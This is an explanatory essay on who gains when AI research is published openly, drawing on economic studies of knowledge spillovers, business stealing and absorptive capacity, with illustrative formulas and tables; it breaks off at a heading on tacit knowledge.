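# Who benefits when AI safety and capabilities research is published openly

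## What is published, and what counts as a benefit

Open research in artificial intelligence (AI) is work that researchers make available to anyone, usually as a paper on a public server and sometimes with code, data or a working AI system attached. Universities, companies and independent groups all publish this way. Reading the research costs almost nothing, but using it can require specialist staff, data, a product to sell and large amounts of computing power ("compute"), which AI firms have in very unequal amounts. Open publication may therefore mostly help the firms that were already ahead. That possibility matters to anyone deciding what to do with a new way of making AI systems more capable, or with a discovery about how they go wrong.

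The AI field developed with strong norms of openness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, citing possible misuse, and researchers publicly debated whether it should have. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) raised a separate concern about resources in *The De-democratization of AI*, describing a "compute divide" in which firms were crowding universities out of the top conferences. More recently, Bratton (2026) reported in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, were moving to publish less.

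### The forms of disclosure

A research group that publishes openly can release several kinds of output, each separately from the others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Readers need different skills and resources to use each of these.

The least a group can release is an announcement that a system can now do some task, with little or no explanation of how. Nobody can build anything directly from that, but it shows that the task is possible. A team with its own research programme can use that knowledge to decide what to work on for the next few months. Most other readers can do very little with it.

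A method paper also describes the model's design, the training procedure, and the kind of data used. A skilled team can try to rebuild the system from it, though the attempt may fail. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, treats a technical report as enough to understand a model's performance and uses, but not necessarily enough to reproduce it. Publishing the code removes some of the rebuilding work. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to matter most to less capable groups, because the strongest could write it themselves from the paper. Packaged tools require even less skill, because people can run them without understanding how they work.

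Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and adapt it to a new purpose, without paying for the training. The lowest class in the Model Openness Framework, which consists of weights, architecture and basic documentation, is enough to let people modify a model and build a business on it. People who want to check the developer's claims need more. The middle class adds the training and evaluation code and the evaluation data, but only the top class, which includes the training datasets and intermediate versions of the model, supports full reproduction. A release can therefore let people use a model without giving them what they need to check it. Official definitions differ on how much a developer must release. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source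 AI, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it, requires code, parameters and information about the data.

Evaluation findings are test results about a model, such as how well it writes software or how often it helps with dangerous requests. Customers can use them to compare products, developers to fix faults, and regulators to judge risks. The findings do not give readers the ability to build the model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) relies on this distinction in proposing a four-level disclosure ladder that would let researchers show their evidence to vetted outsiders without making the capability public.

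Researchers feel more obliged to share some of these than others. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). While 84% said that authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Support for mandatory sharing was strongest for the description, which demands a lot of the reader, and weakest for the model, which demands much less. This norm favours readers with capacity, whether or not anyone intended it to.

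### Capability results and safety findings

A capability result is research showing that, or how, an AI system can do more, or do the same at lower cost. For example, OpenAI showed with GPT-2 that a language model could produce large amounts of text that a person might plausibly have written. A safety finding reveals, measures or reduces a danger from AI systems. A clear example is the discovery, published in 2013, that tiny deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. It exposed a weakness but did not in itself make any classifier more accurate.

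Some research advances both safety and capabilities. Scalable oversight, for example, is research on supervising AI systems at tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. Developers want it in order to catch bad behaviour, but they can also use better ways of judging a system's answers to train it to give better ones. In the forum discussion *On closed door AI safety research*, one commenter called it "quite useful for capabilities" and said that labs probably wouldn't publish it by default for that reason. This is one person's opinion, not a measurement, though the mechanism is plausible.

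Sorting research by its purpose instead would not reliably show who benefits. A group may publish an oversight method to make AI systems safer, and a company may use it to sell a better product. A 2016 survey that Zhang and colleagues cite did sort research by purpose, defining safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising risks and not primarily at improving capabilities.

### Who might gain

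The publishing firm itself may benefit. Bostrom observed that openness helps a firm recruit, because researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and that a firm may own something that gains value when others adopt its idea. Its frontier rivals have the staff and chips to try a new method at full scale soon after reading about it. Followers, the developers behind the frontier who can learn from what the leaders reveal, avoid the work of discovery and some dead ends. A startup that builds products on other people's models gains more from weights and tools than from a training method it cannot afford to run.

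Academics gain material to study, test and teach from. They gain less from claims about the largest systems because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns, research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge them. The public benefits mostly indirectly, through cheaper or better products and outside scrutiny. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the discovery of security defects and support for research on bias among the benefits. Bostrom qualified the hope that free software would have an equalising effect by noting that people need the hardware and skill to use it.

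People who would misuse the work can benefit too. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, and published it with its code so that others could prepare defences, but a propagandist could read the release as well. Counting a gain as a benefit therefore doesn't mean approving of it, and a total across all seven groups would include some gains that most people want and some that almost nobody wants.

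### Absolute and relative gains

A group gains in the absolute sense if publication lets it do more than before, and in the relative sense if its position improves against someone else's. A group can gain in the absolute sense but lose in the relative sense. Suppose that a leading developer can run 100 large experiments a month, a follower 40 and a university group 1. Someone then publishes a method for running more experiments on the same chips. The leader has engineers to spare and gets the full 20% improvement, while the follower gets 15% and the university group 10%.

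| | Before | After, if the method is new to everyone | After, if the leader already had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Follower | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| University group | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Leader's margin over the follower | 60 | 74 | 54 |
| Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

When the method is new to everyone, all three gain, and the leader pulls further ahead in both margin and multiple. About 77% of the added experiments are the leader's. Even if all three had gained the full 20%, the margin would have grown from 60 to 72, while the multiple would have stayed at 2.5. In the last column, the leader had already found the method in private, so it learns nothing from the paper and the follower closes part of the gap.

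A hospital using an AI system to read scans cares how good the system is and hardly at all about which developer is ahead, but developers competing for the same customers care a great deal about who is ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs racing for a commercial prize while each adds to a shared risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A common rule on how much compute goes to research would extend this to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result depends on each finding moving all labs forward together, which would not happen if some labs were better able to use what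 they read. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that open research mainly helps the best-resourced firms runs as follows.

1. Published knowledge is free to read.
2. Using it takes capacity: skilled people, compute, data and products.
3. In AI, a few firms hold most of that capacity.
4. So most of the gain from publication goes to those firms.
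5. So people who publish capability or safety work should take this into account.

Published papers are nearly always free to read, but what comes with them may be restricted. The licence for Llama 2, for example, limits what people can do with the model once they have downloaded it. A more serious limit on access would be firms publishing papers without the most important details, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) does find that developers are most opaque about training data, training compute and how people use their models. Safety claims can also lack detail. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) contends that more consequential claims about frontier safety often come with less disclosure, the opposite of the usual pattern in machine learning.

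People need little or no capacity of their own to benefit from a release that is ready to use. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw, which an attacker can run with very little expertise. The closest equivalents in AI are model weights and packaged tools. Even using a method paper may take less capacity than its publishers suppose. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Coding assistants that could turn a paper into a working system would reduce the capacity needed further.

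Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But not all of that compute is used for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five frontier developers in December 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100 equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1,743,000 at OpenAI (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement). The five developers' total was about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the 20 million or so that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives as the world total for May 2026.

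The AI industry looks less concentrated when measured by business relationships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all firms, to relationships between companies. The index is 0.054 for compute and hardware, equivalent to about 18 firms of equal size, and the equivalent for models is about 28 firms. Concentration had risen even as more firms entered. The index probably understates the dominance of the largest firms because it counts relationships, not revenue. The premise is therefore sound for work that needs frontier-scale compute, but it would be false for a method that runs on a small model and mainly requires skill, which many more organisations have.

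The weakest step in this argument is the one from concentrated capacity to concentrated gains. It assumes that the firms best able to use a finding did not already have it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently. For much AI research, that description may fit followers better than leaders. Bostrom (2017), in a set of slides, likewise says that openness narrows the leading developer's lead. The market evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best models with downloadable weights were only four months behind the best closed ones, so followers are learning from somewhere, though not necessarily from published papers. Yet *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models took 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, so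 followers can come close in capability and still earn little. The step from capacity to gains would also fail if competition made firms pass most of the gain on to their customers.

Someone could accept all of this and still object that one author's restraint changes little if another group will release the same result next month. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that reasoning and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Another objection is that secrecy can help the leaders more than publication does. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that reduced openness could leave control over AI advances with a few wealthy groups and nations. Concern about who gains might then be a reason to publish more, or to publish in forms that readers with fewer resources can use. With safety findings,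 it may even be welcome for the largest firms to gain the most, since they train the systems that most need fixing.

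## Knowledge spillovers and losses to rivals

A firm's research can both help and harm other firms. Some of what the firm learns reaches others that did not pay for the work and makes them more productive, which economists call a knowledge spillover. The research may also improve the firm's own products enough to win customers from its competitors, which economists call business stealing. A company that uses similar technology in a different market is affected only by the spillover, while one that sells a similar product made in a different way is affected only by business stealing.

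A firm ignores the benefits that its research gives to others, so spillovers lead it to do less research than would be best for society. But it counts sales taken from a rival as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer, so business stealing can lead it to do too much. When a firm publishes its research, the balance between the two effects determines how much readers gain and how much of that gain comes at the firm's expense.

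Older studies could not easily separate knowledge spillovers from losses to rivals because they treated all the research in an industry as one pool that might both help and hurt a firm. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology often sell different products. Their 2010 draft gives the example of IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel. All four patented in similar fields, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors.

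### Measuring closeness and exposure

The method starts with the share of each firm's patents that falls into each of 426 technology classes. The closeness of firms i and j in technology is the correlation between their two lists of shares, without subtracting the averages:

TECHᵢⱼ = Σₖ TᵢₖTⱼₖ ÷ √(Σₖ Tᵢₖ² × Σₖ Tⱼₖ²)

Here Tᵢₖ is the share of firm i's patents in class k. Firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and firms with no class in common score 0. If one firm has 60% of its patents in chips and 40% in software, and another has the reverse, they score 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.92. Closeness in product markets, SICᵢⱼ, uses the same formula but replaces patent shares with each firm's shares of sales across narrowly defined industries. If the first firm sells only computers and the second only telephones, their market closeness is 0.

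The next step is to add up the research around each firm, giving more weight to closer firms:

SPILLTECHᵢₜ = Σ TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼₜ

SPILLSICᵢₜ = Σ SICᵢⱼ × Gⱼₜ

Both sums run over every firm j except i. Gⱼₜ is firm j's stock of research and development (R&D) in year t, which is its accumulated past R&D spending, reduced by 15% a year for ageing. If the telephone maker has an R&D stock of $10 billion, it adds $9.2 billion to the computer maker's technology pool and nothing to that firm's market pool. Bloom and colleagues estimated how a firm's market value, patents, productivity and own R&D changed as each pool grew, comparing each firm with itself over time. Their model predicts that a bigger technology pool raises a firm's market value, patents and productivity, while a bigger market pool lowers its market value without changing its knowledge.

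A firm's success may be correlated with its neighbours' research even if it learns nothing from them, because when a field becomes promising, every firm in it may spend more on research and also do better. Tax changes help separate this explanation from spillovers. US federal and state governments have changed their R&D tax credits at different times, and a firm's tax bill depends on where its inventors work and on its past spending. Bloom and colleagues calculated each firm's tax cost of doing research, predicted its R&D from that cost, and used the predictions instead of actual spending in the two pools. If a firm's productivity rises after its technological neighbours get a tax cut, a scientific breakthrough common to all of them is a less likely explanation.

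### The estimates

Bloom and colleagues found that knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing, and that the returns to society from R&D were at least twice the returns to the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) repeated the analysis with almost three times as many firms and data to 2015, although its patent data stop in 2006. The table shows both sets of estimates as the change associated with a 10% larger pool.

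| | 2013 study (705 firms, to 2001) | 2019 update (1,985 firms, to 2015) | 2019 update, using tax changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, larger technology pool | +3.7% | +3.1% | +1.0% |
| Market value, larger market pool | −0.8% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Productivity, larger technology pool | +1.8% | +2.3% | +2.8% |
| Productivity, larger market pool | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The productivity results are stronger evidence than the market value results that knowledge moves between firms, because they hold up in the tax test. In that test, the benefit to market value shrinks by two-thirds and is only weakly significant, while the loss to product rivals barely changes. Lucking and colleagues suggest that good news about a technology may raise share prices and research spending together, which would inflate the estimated benefit when the tax test isn't used.

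Lucking and colleagues calculate the social return by multiplying the typical ratio of output to R&D stock, 2.345, by the sum of two effects on output: 0.015 from a firm's own R&D and 0.231 from spillovers. The result is 57.7%, so an extra dollar of R&D stock raises yearly output across all firms by about 58 cents. For the private return, they replace the spillover term with 0.043, half of the business-stealing estimate, which gives 13.6%. They use half because they assume that half of a rival's lost value is lost output and the rest is lower prices. About three-quarters of the private return in this calculation is output taken from rivals. The 2013 study's equivalent figures were 55.0% for the social return and 20.7% for the private return. The ratio of social to private returns rose from about three to about four, mainly because the estimated effect of a firm's R&D on its own output fell.

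These returns are calculated on the strong simplifying assumption that all firms are the same size and equally connected to one another, which is far from true of AI. The calculation also measures output, so it misses some of the benefit to customers and would count a dangerous product as a gain if people bought it. Still, the broad conclusion that social returns substantially exceed private ones is common. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reaches it too, and cites estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 of R&D.

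The results differ widely between industries. In the 2010 draft by Bloom and colleagues, private and social returns were roughly equal for drug companies, and business stealing accounted for more than 80% of the private return. They suggest that some of this research went into slightly modified versions of competitors' drugs. Computer hardware showed both spillovers and business stealing, while telecommunications equipment showed spillovers but no significant business stealing. So the average across American industry is a poor guide to the balance between the two in any one market, including the market for AI models.

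### The result for small firms

Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' R&D brings lower social returns. Small firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they discover. In the 2010 draft, average technological closeness to other firms was 0.029 for the smallest quarter of firms and 0.054 for the largest quarter, so a dollar of research at a large firm reached more firms that could use it. This finding concerns knowledge flowing out of small firms, not how well they use other people's research.

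The method could not easily have shown that small firms absorb less. Its formula weights outside research by how similar two firms' patents are, and has no term for the learning firm's staff or equipment. Closeness is the same in both directions, so a firm in a niche has a smaller pool to learn from. That reflects how relevant the research is to the firm, not the firm's ability to use it, which economists call absorptive capacity. The sample also included few small firms. Only 13% of the observations in the 2010 draft came from firms with fewer than 500 employees, and all of those firms were listed on the stock market.

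In their main estimates, Lucking and colleagues estimate a single percentage effect for all firms, so the form of their equation implies larger absolute gains for larger firms. If a 10% larger technology pool raises every firm's output by 2.3%, a firm with $10 billion in sales gains about $230 million and a firm with $100 million gains about $2.3 million. Most of the absolute gain would therefore go to the largest firms, even if every reader were equally good at using published research.

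### Firms publish less when rivals use their science

Spillovers from R&D include any knowledge that leaks out of a firm, whether or not the firm meant to reveal it. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) addresses publication more directly. It matches 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015 to the patents that cited them. It treats a citation in a firm's own patent as a sign that the firm used its research, and a citation in a competitor's patent as a sign that the knowledge reached a rival, with more weight given to closer competitors.

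Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that firms produce more research when their own inventions use it and less when rivals use it. In their March 2020 manuscript, one more citation from a rival's patent goes with about 0.21 fewer papers a year at the sample average, and one more from the firm's own patents goes with about 0.33 more. The average publishing firm produced 19 papers a year, although the median firm produced only one. By these estimates, about 0.64 citations from a firm's own patents offset one from a rival's, and the ratio for market value is nearly the same, at 0.63.

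Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal. When they use state tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting that are unrelated to scientific opportunity, the estimated harm from rival citations grows. They have no such test for internal citations, so part of that effect may arise because firms both publish and patent more in promising fields. Two findings do support their reading. More publishing was associated only with internal citations to papers no more than five years old when the patent was granted, and only with citations from the firm's more valuable patents. If internal citations merely reflected a firm's size, citations to older papers and from less valuable patents should have shown the same association.

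The same research is often useful both inside and outside the firm. Papers that the firm's own patents cited received 1.1 outside citations on average, compared with 0.1 for other papers. One example is Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, whose discoveries often ended up at Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox still earned enough from inventions near its main business, such as the laser printer, to recoup its investment in the laboratory, at least for a time. Most of the outside use in the data was fairly harmless to the publisher. A firm with cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but this fell to 3.1 when each citation was weighted by how close the two companies were in the market.

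Arora and colleagues also looked at how a firm's market value varies with other firms' research, and their results only partly agree with the earlier studies. In their sample, more total R&D by technologically similar firms was associated with a lower market value, whereas Bloom and colleagues had found a higher one. When Arora and colleagues separated papers from patents, a 10% larger stock of rivals' papers was associated with a market value about 1.7% higher, and a 10% larger stock of rivals' patents with one about 2.7% lower. Rivals' published science seems to help a firm, while their patents signal competing products and legal barriers. This is some of the best evidence that direct competitors benefit from what a firm publishes.

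Rivals' patents increasingly cited companies' scientific papers, and these citations grew faster than companies' citations to their own papers. Arora and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies moved from research towards development. By 2018, only about a fifth of US business R&D spending went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

### When rivals share both a technology and a market

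Frontier AI developers train similar models and sell them to many of the same customers, so they are close in both technology and market. Suppose developer A has a technology pool of $100 billion and a market pool of $40 billion. The technology pool is larger because it includes chipmakers and software companies that do not compete with A. Developer B has an R&D stock of $20 billion and a closeness to A of 0.9 on both measures. If B increases its stock by half, it adds $9 billion to each of A's pools, which raises the technology pool by 9% and the market pool by 22.5%.

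| Effect on A's market value | Knowledge spillover | Business stealing | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2019 estimates | +2.8% | −1.7% | +1.1% |
| 2019 estimates using tax changes | +0.9% | −1.7% | −0.8% |

The spillover raises A's value and business stealing lowers it, so whether A gains or loses overall depends on which estimate of the spillover is right. A company with the same technology pool but no customers in common with B would gain 0.9% to 2.8% and lose nothing. The dollar amounts are invented and the estimates come from American firms in general, so the percentages are not a forecast for AI. But the example shows why the finding that spillovers outweigh business stealing on average may not hold between direct competitors. When a market has few sellers, each one makes up a large share of its rivals' market pools.

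Developer B's decision to publish its research mainly affects how much its rival, developer A, can learn. B's improved product can win A's customers either way, so once B has done the research, A would usually prefer B to publish. But a third developer can use the same paper to improve its own product, which reduces A's gain. If all the developers improve together and compete on price, much of the benefit may pass to their customers.

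The spillover to A hurts B. The estimated loss of 0.21 papers per rival citation assumes a competitor with a market closeness of 0.3, the sample average. At 0.9, the same formula gives a loss of about 0.66 papers, and B would need about two internal citations to offset one from A. This extrapolates well beyond the typical firm in the data, but it is clear enough that firms surrounded by close rivals have the most to lose by publishing, and that those rivals are well placed to gain. Some benefits of publishing, such as easier recruitment, go to the publisher and reduce its loss.

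Competition can also make firms do more research. Lucking and colleagues found that when the pool of rivals' R&D was 10% larger, a firm's own R&D spending was about 0.5% higher relative to sales, and the relationship strengthened after 1995. Common shocks may explain part of this, since the estimate is less certain when they use tax changes to isolate the effect. If the effect is real, B's expansion would prompt A to spend more, and the race would continue even if neither published anything.

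### What patents miss in AI

Both lines of research rely on patents, which record only some of the knowledge spillovers in AI. A developer that reads a paper and changes how it trains its next model need not file a patent, and may prefer to keep the change secret, since a patent would have to disclose it. Patents can also miss a team's decision to drop an approach after reading that it failed elsewhere, or to start a project because a competitor has shown that it can work. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they can use published code or model weights without citing anything.

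The closeness measure might also place two developers far apart even if their training methods were almost identical, because each held only a few patents, one in user interfaces and the other in data centres, for example. Bloom and colleagues tried a version that treats two patent classes as related when the same firms often patent in both, and it gave larger spillover estimates. This suggests that the cruder categories had missed some spillovers, but reclassifying patents cannot capture methods that nobody patented.

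Patent citations are a reasonable measure in the industries for which economists developed them. Arora and colleagues checked their citation measure against a 1994 survey of industrial laboratory directors, and found that firms whose patents cited more corporate papers also rated other firms' research as more important to their own projects. That is good evidence for manufacturing in the 1990s. But the main sample consists of listed American manufacturers with at least one patent, and it ends in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. It excludes many of the readers who matter for AI, because it leaves out universities, private startups and foreign firms.

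These gaps distort the results in different directions. Missing citations from rivals would hide some of the harm to AI firms that publish. But a firm that uses its own research to train a better model may not patent the improvement, so the data would also miss some of its private benefit. The ratio of 0.64 could therefore be too high or too low for AI. Citations can also overstate use, because a patent may mention a paper only as background. A better test for AI would track methods from papers into code and released models, though it would still miss what developers adopt in private.

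## Absorptive capacity, or why free knowledge is not equally usable

The spillover estimates do not account for how well each firm can use outside research. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) had already proposed a model that does. They argued that firms do research both to invent things and to be able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal did much better at learning another language, LISP, than beginners did, partly because they understood the underlying concepts. Similarly, a company without the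 right staff can download a paper as easily as its rival can, but may not see why the paper matters.

### The share of outside knowledge that a firm can use

In the 1989 model, the knowledge that a firm gains in a given period is:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

Here z is the firm's new knowledge, and M is its own research, measured so that one unit of research produces one unit of knowledge. ΣMⱼ is the total research of its rivals, and θ is the fraction of this that leaks or that they publish. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. Absorptive capacity is γ, the fraction of all this outside knowledge that the firm can use. It ranges from 0, when the firm learns only from its own work, to 1, when it uses everything available.

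The model's central assumption is that γ rises with M, but by less and less. The model also assumes that γ falls as outside knowledge gets harder to learn. Cohen and Levinthal did not specify the curve, but Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, uses γ = 1 − e^(−M/δ), where δ is the difficulty of learning. Suppose this curve applies to an industry with two firms, one of which does ten times as much research as the other. Half of each firm's research reaches its rival (θ = 0.5), universities supply 200 units of knowledge, and δ is 50.

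| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Own research (M) | 100 | 10 |
| Outside knowledge available (θΣMⱼ + T) | 205 | 250 |
| Share it can use (γ) | 86% | 18% |
| Outside knowledge it uses | 177 | 45 |
| Total new knowledge (z) | 277 | 55 |

The smaller firm has more outside research to learn from, because its rival does more, but it can use much less of it. Learning from outside widens the gap in new knowledge between the two firms from 90 units to 222, but it reduces the ratio between them from ten to one to five to one.

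If universities then publish another 100 units, the split depends on how hard the new work is to learn.

| Difficulty (δ) | Larger firm gains | Smaller firm gains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10) | 100 | 63 | 1.6 |
| Moderate (50) | 86 | 18 | 4.8 |
| Hard (500) | 18 | 2 | 9.2 |

The larger firm always gains more, but less than ten times as much, because each extra unit of research adds less to γ than the one before. At moderate difficulty, five small firms would together gain slightly more than the large one, because they can all use the same paper.

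According to Cohen and Levinthal, outside knowledge is harder to use when it is complex, poorly targeted to the firm's needs, dependent on earlier findings or hard to put in writing, or when its field moves so fast that keeping up takes a large staff. At the extreme where a user needs no expertise, a firm's own research makes no difference to what it can absorb. Packaged AI tools are closer to that extreme than method papers are.

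Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that γ in this model depends only on the firm's own research, however much others produce. If the amount of published work doubled, both firms would absorb twice as much without hiring anyone. That seems unlikely for a small team that already has more papers than it can read, so the example probably overstates how much such a team would gain if others published much more.

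### Spillovers can encourage research

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, spillovers can give a firm a reason to do more research as well as a reason to do less. An extra unit of research produces one unit of knowledge directly, and it also raises the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use. Its full yield is:

1 + γ′(θΣMⱼ + T)

where γ′ is the rise in γ from one more unit of M. In the two-firm example, this comes to about 1.6 units of knowledge for the larger firm and 5.1 for the smaller one. The more knowledge others release, the more the firm gains by being able to use it.

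This encouraging effect should be most likely to outweigh the loss to rivals when the knowledge is hard to learn and the firms' products compete only weakly, so that a rival's progress does the firm little harm. Frontier AI developers meet the first condition better than the second. Arora and colleagues found the discouraging effect in American companies, which published fewer papers when rivals' patents cited their science.

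Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which heads of research laboratories rated how much various sciences mattered to progress in their industry. They could not observe learning directly, so they looked for its effect on spending. If firms do research in order to learn, useful outside knowledge should prompt more research when it is harder to absorb. They assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less targeted to firms' needs. A one-point higher rating on the seven-point scale went with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales for a basic science and lower by about 0.08% of sales for an applied science.

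Computer science was an exception. Cohen and Levinthal classed it as applied, but its effect was similar to that of some basic sciences. They thought this might be because the field was moving so fast. When they looked at four groups of industries separately, they found that firms in chemicals and electrical equipment spent more on research where spillovers were greater, although the result fell just short of significance under one of their statistical methods. This is reasonable evidence that firms invest in order to learn, but their spending doesn't show how much they absorbed.

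Leahy and Neary show that when firms must invest to absorb knowledge, a firm's own research is worth more to it and its rivals' research is worth less. This narrows the gap between private and social returns to research. Society may still want more research than firms choose to do, but less of the benefit is free to its recipients.

### Catching up and falling behind

Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, reviewed the research that followed from Cohen and Levinthal's idea. They concluded that knowledge in the public domain is less of a public good than economists usually assume, because people and institutions must invest before they can use it. But they did not conclude that the leaders always gain most. In the growth models they discuss, a country's productivity grows at the rate:

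g = n(s − 1) + m(F/A − 1)

The first term is growth from the country's own innovation, where n is how intensively it innovates and s is the factor by which each innovation multiplies productivity. The second term is growth from imitation, where m is how intensively the country adopts technology from the frontier, F is productivity at the frontier and A is the country's own productivity. If m is 5%, imitation adds 5 percentage points of growth to a country at half the frontier's productivity and 15 points to one at a quarter, because the country further behind has more to copy.

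However, a country's ability to imitate may fall as it gets further behind. In one model that Aghion and Jaravel describe, the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. If m drops to 1% for the country at a quarter of the frontier level, imitation adds only 3 points, less than the country ahead of it gets. Aghion and Jaravel warn that without help with education and research, laggards may never catch up, and the world could divide into two groups. Leahy and Neary cite a study by Blomström and Kokko that found a similar pattern among firms. Local companies learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest.

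Cohen and Levinthal describe a version of this in firms, which they call "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice later opportunities there, and the cost of catching up rises the longer it waits. Being rich or established does not prevent this. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, a number of established manufacturers, whose experience was in the older technology, left the industry.

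### How established firms respond to university science

University research offers a good test of what companies do with freely available knowledge. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015. They distinguished between the scientific papers, PhD graduates and patented inventions that universities produce. They matched papers to each company by the fields it had published in, and inventions by the technologies it had patented. For graduates, they used a machine-learning model to compare the text of PhD dissertations with that of the company's patents.

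The spillover studies used tax changes to rule out the effect of a field becoming more promising. For the same purpose, the working paper uses politically driven changes in federal research budgets. Arora and colleagues predicted each agency's research budget from the changing political makeup of the congressional subcommittees that set agency budgets, then traced which agencies funded the science relevant to each company. Companies in different fields could then see different changes in the supply of relevant science for reasons unrelated to how promising that science was. The method assumes that these budget changes affect companies only through public science, so it would be less reliable if the same agencies also gave the companies more research contracts.

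The table shows how companies responded when each kind of university output rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The last column counts employees listed in *American Men & Women of Science*, a directory of scientists.

| Increase in | Company patents | Company papers | Listed scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
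| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

Established companies did more research and earned higher profits when more relevant graduates were available, but did less research and earned lower profits when universities patented more inventions. Arora and colleagues suggest that these inventions were on balance a source of competition, because startups were using them. Both effects were strong, whereas abstract findings hardly affected the companies' research.

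Arora and colleagues conclude that established companies have limited ability to absorb abstract ideas. Their results could also mean that companies use papers to improve products without changing how much they patent or publish, or that the effect takes years to appear. *Management Science* had accepted the later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, by April 2026, according to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026). This version is more cautious. It reports "little direct contemporaneous response on average", which leaves room for delayed or indirect effects. It also finds that university papers and company research reinforced each other more in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier.

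The 2023 working paper describes AI as an exception to large companies' general withdrawal from scientific research. Companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. Frontier AI developers are therefore probably more like the firms near the frontier than like the average listed company. The later results support the premise that firms need capacity to use published knowledge, but a stronger response from leading firms does not prove that they profit more.

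Companies also do research for reasons other than learning. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that large American firms near the frontier were especially likely to invest in sciences where American universities lagged. An earlier version dates the rise of this research to the 1920s. These firms seem to have been making up for missing public science, so a large research department doesn't always mean that a firm depends on what others publish.

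### Tacit knowledge and the people who carry it

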